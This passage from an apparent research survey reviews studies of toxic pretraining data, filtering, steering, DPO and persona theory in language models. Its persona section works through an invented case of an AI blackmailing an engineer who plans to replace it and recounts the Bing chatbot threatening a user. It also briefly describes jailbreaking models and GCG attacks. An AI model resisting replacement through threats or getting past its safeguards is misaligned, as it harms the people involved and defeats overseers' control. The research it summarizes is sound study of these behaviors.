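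| Situation | GPT-2 | Model trained on C4 |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 33% | 16% |
| Harmless prompts | 48% | 44% |
| Toxic prompts | 88% | 87% |

Toxic text was seven times as common in GPT-2's training corpus as in the other model's. GPT-2 was twice as likely to produce toxic text without a prompt, but almost equally likely when both models were given half a sentence to continue. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size and design, but the result is what one would expect from conditional prediction.

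Training text still affects how likely a model is to produce toxic output. Gehman and colleagues also trained GPT-2 further on web documents, using only non-toxic documents for one version and only toxic ones for another. After harmless prompts, the toxicity probability fell from 48% to 23% for the first version and rose to 77% for the second. Both versions started from the same model, so the difference must come from the added text.

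### Filtering an entire pretraining corpus

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the most thorough test of filtering, reported in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of C4 and of the Pile, a mixture of 22 sources that includes books, Wikipedia, scientific papers and computer code. Their copy of C4 included the pages that the original word list would have removed.

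In the toxicity experiments, models trained on text without documents that scored above 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3 on Perspective. Another model trained on text without the *least* toxic documents, and another on text filtered with the word list.

The researchers measured toxic output with RealToxicityPrompts, without fine-tuning the models. To test how well the models recognized toxicity, they fine-tuned each one on three labeled datasets. Social Bias Frames covers offensive stereotypes, Toxigen covers subtle hostility toward minorities, and DynaHate contains hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. DynaHate supplied two of the four recognition tests.

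The table gives the results for C4. The recognition column is the plain average of the four AUC scores.

| Documents removed | Text kept | Toxicity probability, harmless prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 (least toxic) | 92% | 49.6% | 87.8% | 90.1 |
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9 |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 41.9% | 84.3% | 88.3 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | 40.3% | 81.1% | 88.1 |
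| Above 0.7 | 86% | 34.8% | 71.3% | 87.5 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 87.3 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | 19.8% | 55.0% | 84.3 |
| Any with a listed word | 79% | 31.8% | 74.7% | 87.3 |

Filtering at the strictest threshold cut the probability of toxic output after harmless prompts by more than half. In a separate test with prompts about gender, race and religion, filtering reduced the share of single continuations that were toxic from 3.9% to 1.2%.

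The effect on recognition was much smaller. Removing everything that scored above 0.5 lowered the average recognition score by 1.6 points, while the toxicity probability after harmless prompts fell by almost 12 points. At the strictest threshold, the average recognition score fell by 4.6 points, but most of that drop came from DynaHate, where the two scores fell by about 7 and 9 points. The scores on the other collections fell by less than 2 points.

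Longpre and colleagues could train only one model for each version of the text, so some of the small differences may be chance. They report results for unfiltered C4 twice, and the Social Bias Frames score is 91.2 in one place and 93.1 in the other. A change of a point or two on a single test therefore means little. The average across tests is steadier (88.9 and 88.8), and it fell each time they lowered the filtering threshold, so filtering probably does reduce a model's ability to recognize toxicity.

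Having less text to learn from is unlikely to be the main reason the filtered models were worse at recognizing toxicity. In another experiment, the researchers removed 54% of C4 with a filter for writing quality, and average recognition rose to 90.3. Toxicity filtering also lowered the models' question answering scores, by 2.7% on average at the strictest threshold, and the loss of text is a more plausible cause of that drop.

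*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) controls for the amount of text, but it uses very small models and measures social bias instead of toxic output. About 3.4% of the sentences in the corpus were toxic or hateful. Removing them reduced bias significantly, and by more than removing an equal number of non-toxic sentences did.

Longpre and colleagues found the same trade-off on the Pile, but filtering reduced toxic output less than it had with C4, even though the 0.3 threshold again removed about 40% of the text. The toxicity probability fell from 44.4% to 31.4% after harmless prompts and from 88.9% to 78.5% after toxic prompts. Average recognition fell from 88.6 to 86.2.

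### How far filtering can go

Welbl and colleagues filtered their copy of C4 much more strictly, with thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The 0.05 threshold kept only 22% of the documents. The toxicity probability fell from 44% to 17% after harmless prompts and from 87% to 41% after toxic ones.

A model trained only on documents with very low toxicity scores still produced text that Perspective scored as toxic for about one harmless prompt in six. Checking the output worked better. When the researchers let the model trained on unfiltered data try up to four times for each continuation and used a separate classifier to pick an acceptable one, the toxicity probabilities were 5% and 31%.

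The strictest filter also made the model worse at predicting ordinary C4 text, to about the level of a model less than a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. Its average loss rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic ones, which shows that it had learned much less about toxic language. Its ability to recognize toxicity fell only modestly. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.73, down from 0.78.

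Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate the toxicity of each continuation. The raters agreed that filtering had made the models less toxic, but most of the heavily filtered models' continuations that scored above 0.75 on Perspective were false positives. Of the strictest model's text that Perspective scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay".

Using one classifier to measure both training text and output complicates any comparison between them. A filter based on Perspective removes text that Perspective scores as toxic, including some harmless text, and a model trained on the rest will tend to get low toxicity scores from Perspective. Part of the correlation between the two scores may therefore reflect the classifier's errors rather than a change in how harmful the model's output is.

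### Results that the amount of toxic text does not predict

Several of Longpre and colleagues' results suggest that toxic output depends on more than the overall share of toxic text in the corpus, so a developer may not be able to estimate it from that share alone.

The quality filter keeps text that resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, and removes the rest. Applying it raised the toxicity probability after harmless prompts from 41.8% to between 44.0% and 46.0%, depending on the threshold. This increase is unexpected because, in both C4 and the Pile, text that the filter rated highly was about as toxic as text that it rated poorly.

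Removing the *highest*-quality text also raised it, to 44.3%. The increases are small but may be real. Because opposite changes had the same effect, the unfiltered model might have scored unusually low by chance. But a model trained on nearly the same data, without the 2% of text that scored above 0.95 for toxicity, also scored lower, at 41.9%.

Removing individual sources from the Pile produced another odd result. Wikipedia makes up about 2% of the text, and very little of it is toxic. Leaving it out can therefore have raised the overall share of toxic text only slightly. The toxicity probability after harmless prompts nevertheless rose from 45.4% to 49.4%, the largest change from removing any source. (The full Pile also has two reported results, 44.4% and 45.4%, which gives some idea of the uncertainty.)

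Removing books had a more predictable effect. Books were the most profane and sexually explicit source in the Pile, though they also rated high for quality. Removing them lowered the toxicity probability after harmless prompts to 43.5% and lowered recognition by about 1%. General web pages made up more than a quarter of the text, and removing them lowered recognition by about 2% but did not lower the toxicity probability.

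Deleting the least toxic 8% of C4 made toxic documents' share of the corpus about a twelfth larger, and the toxicity probability after harmless prompts rose by almost a fifth. The resulting model also had the best recognition scores of all the models in the toxicity experiments, on all four tests. We would expect more frequent toxic text to increase toxic output, but not by this much, especially since deleting the most toxic 2% had changed almost nothing.

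One possible explanation is that Wikipedia articles and text with toxicity scores near zero are often dry. Without them, a larger share of the corpus resembles the informal sentences in RealToxicityPrompts, so the model may learn more about how such sentences continue. Longpre and colleagues did not test this, and concluded only that a single measure of quality is too crude to predict the effects of a filter.

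Even the share of toxic text in a corpus is hard to measure. Using Perspective with a threshold of 0.5, Longpre and colleagues removed 24% of their version of C4, whereas Welbl and colleagues found that only 0.6% of documents in theirs scored that high. C4's word-list filter probably explains much of the difference, because it had already removed pages containing listed words from the version Welbl and colleagues used. Anyone quoting a figure for C4's toxicity therefore needs to specify the version.

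### Minority dialects and identities

Toxicity classifiers make some systematic mistakes, and Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) give two reasons in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. People who label training examples are often unfamiliar with African-American English and mistake harmless phrases for insults. Also, many abusive comments target minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in the toxic examples, and a classifier learns to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

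Xu and colleagues studied methods that make a trained model less toxic, such as training it further on non-toxic comments or steering it away from toxic words as it generates text. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

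Pretraining filters had similar effects in Welbl and colleagues' experiments. Their unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on sentences about female actors. The unfiltered model predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about European Americans, but filtering harmed predictions about Hispanic Americans most. African-American English made up only 0.07% of C4's documents even before this filtering, and the filtering widened the gap between the model's performance on it and on White-aligned English. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) cites earlier research associating C4's own filtering with fewer mentions of vulnerable groups.

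A toxicity filter can thus change a model's behavior in ways unrelated to toxicity. The developers meant to reduce the frequency of abuse in the training text, but they also reduced the frequency of ordinary statements by and about the people whom abuse often targets.

The same bias affects measurements of output. When Welbl and colleagues prompted models with tweets, the strictest model had a toxicity probability of 22% for tweets in African-American English and 14% for those in White-aligned English. Human raters judged a smaller sample and found similar levels of toxicity for both.

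### Recognizing without producing

Longpre and colleagues' models were small even for 2023. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for a much larger model, so it is unclear whether the trade-off between toxic output and the ability to recognize toxicity holds at that scale. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), which added 4chan posts to pretraining text, supports the idea that toxic text improves recognition. Other recent experiments suggest that whether the trade-off holds depends on what developers filter out.

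Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. An unfiltered model would have needed only about one seven-thousandth of the training compute used for their largest filtered model to predict medical text equally well.

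These models had learned almost no medicine, but a simple classifier that read their internal activations could still separate medical from non-medical tokens nearly as well as it did with unfiltered models, and the gap was smaller for larger models. After training on sample refusals, the largest model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions.

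Rathi and Radford suggest that recognition survives in this case because the filtered model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Their filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, which supports this explanation, since words from both were unfamiliar. Toxicity filters do weaken recognition, perhaps because toxic sentences consist largely of ordinary words. A model has to know how people use those words to hurt each other, and it learns that from examples.

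This difference may also affect how long the benefits of filtering last. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out text related to biological weapons produced models that resisted later attempts to teach them the subject. It also reports that the models Maini and colleagues had trained on filtered and rewritten web text did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text. A model needs a lot of text to learn a subject missing from its training data, but if it already writes fluent English, it probably needs few examples to learn to be rude.

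*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that producing harmful text and recognizing it can be separate abilities inside a model. The researchers studied finished assistants with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They first bypassed the models' safeguards and collected responses to harmful requests. For each weight, they then estimated how much harder those responses would be to produce if the weight were zero. Finally, they zeroed the weights that mattered most for harmful responses, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

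The researchers removed at most about one weight in 100,000. The models became far less able to produce harmful responses, even when the researchers prevented them from refusing. Weights the researchers had identified using malware requests also mattered for hate speech. The altered models could still largely detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, although they sometimes refused to do so until the researchers started the answer for them.

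The separation was much weaker in base models. Across successive versions of Olmo 3, it developed gradually during post-training, especially once developers trained the model to prefer good responses over bad ones. Orgad and colleagues showed that a model can lose most of its ability to write harmful text and still understand it. But they studied harmful requests rather than casual insults, and they changed weights rather than training text, so their results don't show what a toxicity filter would do to a model of this size. Deleting toxic documents before pretraining is less selective, because a model learns both to understand and to write harmful text from the same documents.

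## Toxic pretraining data and later correction

Longpre and colleagues' filtered models produced less toxic text but were worse at recognizing it. That loss could matter because most people use a language model only after its developers have corrected its behavior, and a model that recognizes toxic text well may be easier to correct. Kenneth Li and three colleagues at Harvard tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. Adding a moderate amount of toxic text to pretraining made their base models more toxic but their corrected models less toxic.

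### Entanglement

A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. These numbers define a point in a many-dimensional space, where a feature such as "this text is toxic" often corresponds to a direction. Moving the activations in that direction strengthens the feature, and moving them the opposite way weakens it.

Models represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions that represent these features therefore cannot all be at right angles to one another. When two directions overlap, changing one feature also changes the other.

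The Harvard researchers define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature:

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over all j other than i

Here v(i) is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1. The product is the cosine of the angle between two directions, so it is 0 when they are at a right angle and 1 when they are the same. The formula drops the sign because weakening a feature also strengthens any feature that points the opposite way.

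Suppose a model has to fit three features into two dimensions. If their directions are 120 degrees apart, each feature has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them are only 10 degrees apart and the third is nearly at right angles to both, the third has an entanglement of about 0.09 and the other two have 0.98. A developer could then adjust the third feature with almost no side effects.

To test whether common features get less entangled directions, the researchers trained tiny four-dimensional models on sequences from three simple repeating processes. Each process had four states, for 12 features in all. However a model arranges 12 directions in four dimensions, at least one has an entanglement of 0.43 or more. The researchers varied the amount of data from one process and trained ten models on each mixture. When that process was rare, its features were more entangled than the others. As its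 data increased, their entanglement fell toward the average for the rest, around 0.8.

If the same is true of toxicity, a model trained on heavily filtered text may represent toxicity in a direction that overlaps with the directions of more common, unrelated features. Suppressing toxicity would then damage the model's other abilities.

### Adding 4chan posts to C4

For a more realistic test, the researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They combined C4, the filtered web collection, with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds.

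This design rules out a loss of clean text as the cause of any harm. The models with more 4chan text therefore trained on more text overall, but their general abilities barely differed, with every mixture averaging 51% or 52% on eight standard benchmarks.

The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to separate toxic from harmless statements in Toxigen. They trained one probe for each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the model with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The 4chan model also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, which are the most useful for correcting a model.

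Probe accuracy measures how easily a classifier can detect toxicity in the activations, not how much toxicity overlaps with other features. The researchers calculated entanglement only for the tiny models, so less entanglement is a plausible but not directly observed explanation for what happened in Olmo-1B.

### Steering the models away from toxicity

Steering changes a model's activations as it writes and leaves its weights alone. The researchers used a method called inference-time intervention, which works as follows:

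1. Train a probe on each attention head.
2. Select the 30 heads with the most accurate probes.
3. Find the direction in each of these heads that separates toxic from harmless text.
4. Shift the activations of these heads toward the harmless side while the model generates text.

A larger shift suppresses toxicity more but is more likely to make the writing worse, so the researchers tried three strengths. They also tried instructing the models to be respectful and avoid toxic content.

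They gave each model 3,000 prompts from Toxigen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective scored the output from 0 to 100. To measure side effects, they calculated each model's loss on ordinary web text. The table compares the models trained with 0% and 10% 4chan text.

| Correction | Toxigen, 0% | Toxigen, 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
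|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without correction, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model on both sets of prompts. Under strong steering, the 4chan model's Toxigen score fell to 2.63, while the clean model's fell only to 19.82.

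That comparison makes the 4chan model look better than it is, because strong steering damaged it more. A model that writes badly enough might seem harmless for that reason alone. The 4chan model's loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, an increase in perplexity of about 84%, while the clean model's loss rose from 2.60 to 2.88, an increase of about 32%.

The 4chan model's advantage on Toxigen is large even when the models are compared at similar losses, which is a fairer comparison. With weak steering, the 4chan model scored 16.25 at a loss of 2.65, and the clean model scored 36.30 at a loss of 2.63. With medium steering, the 4chan model scored 8.19 at a loss of 2.85. The clean model needed strong steering to reach 19.82, at a loss of 2.88.

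The results on RealToxicityPrompts are less impressive. Under weak steering, the 4chan model did somewhat better than the clean one (20.09 against 24.83), but at a loss of about 2.85 the advantage disappeared, with the 4chan model scoring 14.28 and the clean one 13.33. The researchers trained their probes on Toxigen statements, which may have made steering work especially well on Toxigen prompts.

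The plain instruction also allows a fair comparison, since both models had a loss of 2.62 with it. The 4chan model was less toxic on both sets of prompts. The instruction nearly halved the 4chan model's score on RealToxicityPrompts but hardly affected the clean model's.

Toxicity after steering fell as the 4chan share rose to 10%, then increased at higher shares, although it stayed below the clean model's level. The models kept getting better at recognizing toxicity as the share rose to 25%, so better recognition can't fully explain why some models were easier to steer. The researchers recommend that developers find the best share for their own models by experiment.

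### Preference training and supervised fine-tuning

Few developers rely on steering alone, so the researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on example responses and direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

| 4chan share | Fine-tuning, Toxigen | Fine-tuning, RealToxicityPrompts | DPO, Toxigen | DPO, RealToxicityPrompts |
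|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 38.86 | 29.67 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 33.91 | 19.85 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 27.45 | 13.02 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 26.88 | 13.19 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 29.34 | 15.97 |

After DPO, the model pretrained with 10% 4chan text scored less than half as high on RealToxicityPrompts as the clean model, with almost the same loss (2.73 against 2.71). This is stronger evidence than the strong steering results, because toxicity was lower on both sets of prompts with so little extra loss. After supervised fine-tuning, the models differed by only about two points. DPO contrasts good responses with bad ones, so it may make more use of a model's ability to tell them apart, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

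They also attacked the models with GCG, an automated search for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. With so few requests, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### How far the 4chan result carries

The models were small and trained on little text; Olmo 3's pretraining used more than 200 times as much. The choice of toxic text may matter too. Posts on 4chan have their own slang and format, so a model can probably separate them from C4 easily. Toxic passages scattered through novels and news comments might not produce as clear a representation of toxicity. C4 is also unusually clean, and a developer whose corpus already contains a fair amount of abuse may gain nothing by adding more.

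Perspective tends to flag harmless text about minorities as toxic, which matters particularly for Toxigen because its prompts concern 13 demographic groups. Perspective scored every model, but its errors could still affect the models differently if steering made some of them use fewer of the words that trigger false flags.

The experiments provide no evidence about deception or power-seeking, and the Harvard researchers leave behaviors other than toxicity to future work. A slur is usually visible in the text, but a lie can look exactly like an honest statement, and recognizing one may require knowing what the speaker believes. A model pretrained on more text about deception might be easier to train not to deceive people, or it might deceive them more skillfully.

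*IF-GUIDE* (2025) provides evidence for the opposite approach. It estimates how much individual training tokens contribute to toxic output and suppresses their influence during training. The paper reports toxicity up to ten times lower than in uncorrected models and up to three times lower than with methods such as DPO.

The advantage of the 4chan models depends on keeping the correction in place. Without the steering, the model with 10% 4chan text would again be more toxic than the clean one. So it matters whether later training can remove a tendency from a model or only suppress it.

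### How DPO reduces toxicity inside a model

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied toxicity in GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. Each layer contains thousands of neurons. When a neuron responds to the text, it adds a fixed vector to the activations, which makes certain words more likely. The researchers trained a probe to recognize toxic comments and found the 128 neurons whose vectors were closest to the probe's direction. Some promoted swear words, and others insults such as "idiots".

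They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences. For each pair, the loss is

L = − log σ( β [ log (π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log (π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)) ] )

where y⁺ is the preferred continuation, y⁻ is the rejected one, π is the probability under the model in training, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from the original. The loss falls when the model favors the preferred continuation more strongly than the original did. A model can achieve that without forgetting how to write the other one.

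On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text, DPO reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. But the model's weights had hardly changed, and the toxic vectors remained. Many tiny changes elsewhere had shifted the activations so that the toxic neurons responded less. When Lee and colleagues made seven of these neurons ten times as sensitive, the score rose to 0.458. DPO had lowered the model's propensity to write toxic text under these prompts but left its ability to do so almost intact.

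Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, later revised part of this explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which covered GPT-2 medium and three newer models with up to 8 billion parameters. Setting the activity of the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to its post-DPO level reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from slight changes across the whole network. After DPO, about half of the neurons pushed the model away from toxicity and the other half pushed it toward toxicity, with a small net push toward harmless text.

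Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO only thinly masks harmful capabilities, and that small disturbances anywhere in a model might bring them back. The direct demonstration of this is still the GPT-2 experiment, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. Both studies also used DPO on a narrow set of toxic and harmless pairs, much less than the post-training a commercial assistant receives. Other methods may change a model more deeply. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, describes a method meant to erase toxic features from a model's internal representations, and reports good results on GPT-2 and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

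### Reverting to pretraining behavior

If post-training mostly hides a tendency, further training might expose it again. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity and compare a model to springs joined end to end. When the springs are pulled, the stiffest one stretches least. In their theory, the largest dataset acts as the stiffest spring, because further training changes the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size.

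Olmo 3, for example, had about 130 times as much pretraining text as post-training text. A small disturbance should therefore damage its fit to the post-training data about 130 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

The theory makes two strong assumptions. It treats the model as if it trained on all the datasets together, although developers train on them in sequence. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data. Ji and colleagues call the second assumption the theory's main limitation.

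They tested the idea in two ways. First, they saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning and trained each on the outputs of another. Training a later version to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss than the reverse in every comparison across three models and three datasets, though some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327.

Second, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples lost that behavior faster at first, and then the decline slowed. The initial decline was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The researchers interpret the rapid decline as a return toward pretraining behavior and the slowdown as a sign that the model is close to that behavior.

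Some of that fall must come from ordinary learning, since the second stage trained the models on unsafe answers. Still, *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found that performance returned rapidly to baseline, regardless of how long the first round of fine-tuning had lasted.

If corrected models tend to revert, further fine-tuning might move the 4chan models back toward their starting point, which was more toxic than that of the clean models, even if correction had worked better on the 4chan models. The Harvard experiments did not test this.

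### When to introduce safety training

Developers can also begin correcting a model before pretraining ends. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Dylan Sam and colleagues studied the best time to start. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, using the methods of Maini and colleagues, which include rewritten harmful pages, refusal dialogues and warning tokens. One model received this safety material from the start. Two others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining before the safety material was added. A fourth trained only on safe text throughout.

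With ordinary sampling, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, starting at 20% gave the best result. But with the search method that avoids the warning token, starting at the very beginning worked best. Starting early also made safe and harmful text easier to separate in the model's activations, which may be why the search worked better.

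Starting earlier also gave a model more safety material in total, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Sam and colleagues point out that more of this material did not consistently make models safer, which suggests that the amount was not the only factor. As in the 4chan experiments, leaving out harmful subjects entirely did not produce the safest model. But the added text here explained or refused harmful behavior, while the 4chan posts were simply abusive.

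Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, tried adding a label after every short stretch of pretraining text to say whether it was safe. They compared methods in an artificial world of drugs and their effects, where a harmful answer tells someone which drug would cause an injury. When the researchers wrote the start of the model's response, a model trained with such answers filtered out still gave harmful information 30.6% of the time. The rate was 43.0% when the harmful text was rewritten instead, and 7.6% when filtering was combined with regular labels. The models had only 135 million parameters. Their post-training used the same labels, so the benefit may depend on continuing to use them after pretraining.

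The order of training text can matter even when the amount is the same. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, took a one-billion-parameter model partway through pretraining and gave copies of it different final batches of 500 million tokens. One batch contained ordinary web text, and another contained safety text, made up of harmful scenarios and unsafe draft responses along with criticism of them. After identical fine-tuning, the two models refused harmful requests about equally often. After both then went through the same DPO training, meant to make them more helpful, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the model that had finished pretraining on web text and by 24.0 points in the one that had finished on safety text.

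In a further test, two models trained on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. DPO reduced refusals by about 21 points when the safety text came last and by about 36 points when it came first. Because both models saw the same text, the difference is hard to explain by how often a behavior appears in pretraining, or by a theory of elasticity based only on dataset sizes.

The protection shrank with the relative size of the final batch, from 9.1 points when the batch equaled about 1% of the earlier pretraining to about half a point when it equaled roughly 0.01%. The safety text also made the model refuse more harmless requests. A separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' responses were.

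## Personas and whose behavior the model predicts

A training corpus comes from millions of writers, many of whom invent characters, and a model can't predict a diplomat and an internet troll well if it treats them as the same speaker. Some researchers have concluded that a language model learns a wide range of personas, which are characters or kinds of author whose behavior it can predict and produce. The prompt and post-training then determine which persona appears in the output. If they are right, a model's propensity to produce threats depends less on the number of threats in the corpus than on who makes them and how likely the model is to predict that kind of speaker. By contrast, the experiments on toxic text mostly treat toxicity as something a model has more or less of.

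### The model as a simulator

An influential early version of the idea is *Simulators*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer janus posted online in September 2022. janus argued that GPT-3 could write an agent but was not itself one, in the sense of a system that chooses its actions to reach a goal. People who worried about advanced AI at the time mostly imagined a system of that kind. GPT-3 would plan a smuggling route in the voice of a desperate smuggler if prompted to, and would just as readily write a character who wanted the opposite.

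janus compared the model to the laws of physics. Everything a student does in an exam follows those laws, but nobody concludes from a bad grade that the laws of physics haven't studied. In the same way, janus calls the model a simulator and the characters in its output simulacra, and holds that goals and beliefs belong to the simulacra. A model that learns only to predict text could therefore simulate agents with any goal at all, and foolish agents as well as clever ones, up to the limits of its own ability.

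Some people had described GPT-3 as an agent that cares only about playing roles. janus replied that such an agent would be expected to try to make its text easier to predict, or to resist being shut down. Pretraining doesn't reward either behavior, because a model's predictions never affect the text it has to predict next. This argument applies only to base models, since reinforcement learning scores a model on what it writes.

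janus also considered it incomplete to say that a model contains a set of agents and that the prompt selects one. Most prompts appear nowhere in the corpus, and a user can combine familiar words into a character nobody has written about before. The character can also change as the model writes, because every new token becomes part of the prompt. A persona therefore need not have a corpus frequency of its own.

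### Inferring the author

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that language models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the context, and that these representations influence what the models write next. He illustrated this with a toy experiment.

The experiment uses an imaginary encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three kinds of author. Some believe a set of statements A, some believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each containing ten statements by a single author, and trained a small language model on them without indicating who wrote each article.

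About 31% of the articles that the trained model wrote were consistent with an A author, and 33% with a B author. Overall frequencies alone would not produce this. If A and B were equally large and shared no statements, and the model drew each statement according to its frequency in the whole encyclopedia, all ten statements in an article would come from A only about once in a thousand articles (0.5^10 ≈ 0.001). Andreas could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the model's internal state halfway through an article. When he started the model from the average state for A articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time.

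Andreas found a similar pattern in a 2022 test by Lin, Hilton and Evans, who wrote questions to which the most common answer online is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the answers were truthful. The share rose to only 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The training text was the same each time and none of the prompts gave any information about the test questions, so the change must have come from the kind of speaker the prompt suggested.

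### A formula for mixed personas

Andreas's encyclopedia is what statisticians call a mixture model, in which a random process picks an author and the author then writes the text. The same idea gives the probability of a behavior b in a context c:

P(b | c) = Σ P(z | c) × P(b | c, z)

The sum is over personas. P(z | c) is the probability that persona z is speaking in context c, and P(b | c, z) is the probability that this persona then shows behavior b.

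Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system learns that an engineer plans to replace it. The model gives a 2% probability to a hostile AI persona, which blackmails the engineer 80% of the time. The other 98% goes to a helpful persona, which does so 0.1% of the time. The overall rate of blackmail is

0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.017

or about 1.7%, and nearly all of it comes from the hostile persona.

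Now add a dramatic cue to the context, such as a thunderstorm over an empty office. Say the cue is 30 times likelier in text with a hostile AI than in text with a helpful one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the hostile persona becomes

(0.02 × 30) / (0.02 × 30 + 0.98) ≈ 0.38

or about 38%, and the rate of blackmail rises to about 30%. The corpus hasn't changed, and a thunderstorm has nothing to do with blackmail.

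Training can change the hostile persona's starting probability. More stories about hostile AI might raise it to 4%, for example, while post-training might lower it to 0.02%. The rest of the invented example stays the same in this table.

| Hostile persona before the cue | Blackmail without the cue | Blackmail with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.3% | 44% |
| 2% | 1.7% | 30% |
| 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

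Doubling the hostile persona's starting probability from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the rate of the behavior when the cue is absent, but adding the cue at 2% multiplies the rate by 18. The cue adds much less to the rate once post-training has made the hostile persona very unlikely. Blackmail by gangsters and corrupt politicians in the training text adds little to the rate if the context makes it clear that an AI is speaking and the model distinguishes AIs from these characters.

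### Playing a part

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applied the idea to chatbots. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened one user with blackmail and professed love for another. The paper explained such behavior as the chatbot continuing whatever role the conversation has given it. The developer's prompt describes a polite assistant in a few lines, and a long conversation can add to that description or override it. If the conversation starts to resemble a love triangle, the chatbot may play the rejected lover.

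Many characters fit what a chatbot has written so far in a conversation, and their number shrinks as it writes more, whereas most actors settle on a part in advance. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of Twenty Questions in which the chatbot is supposed to think of an object but never chooses one. It gives answers that are consistent with its earlier answers, and if the user regenerates the final reply, it may name a different object that fits just as well. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) again warned against imagining a single, well-defined character that is fixed at the start of a dialogue.

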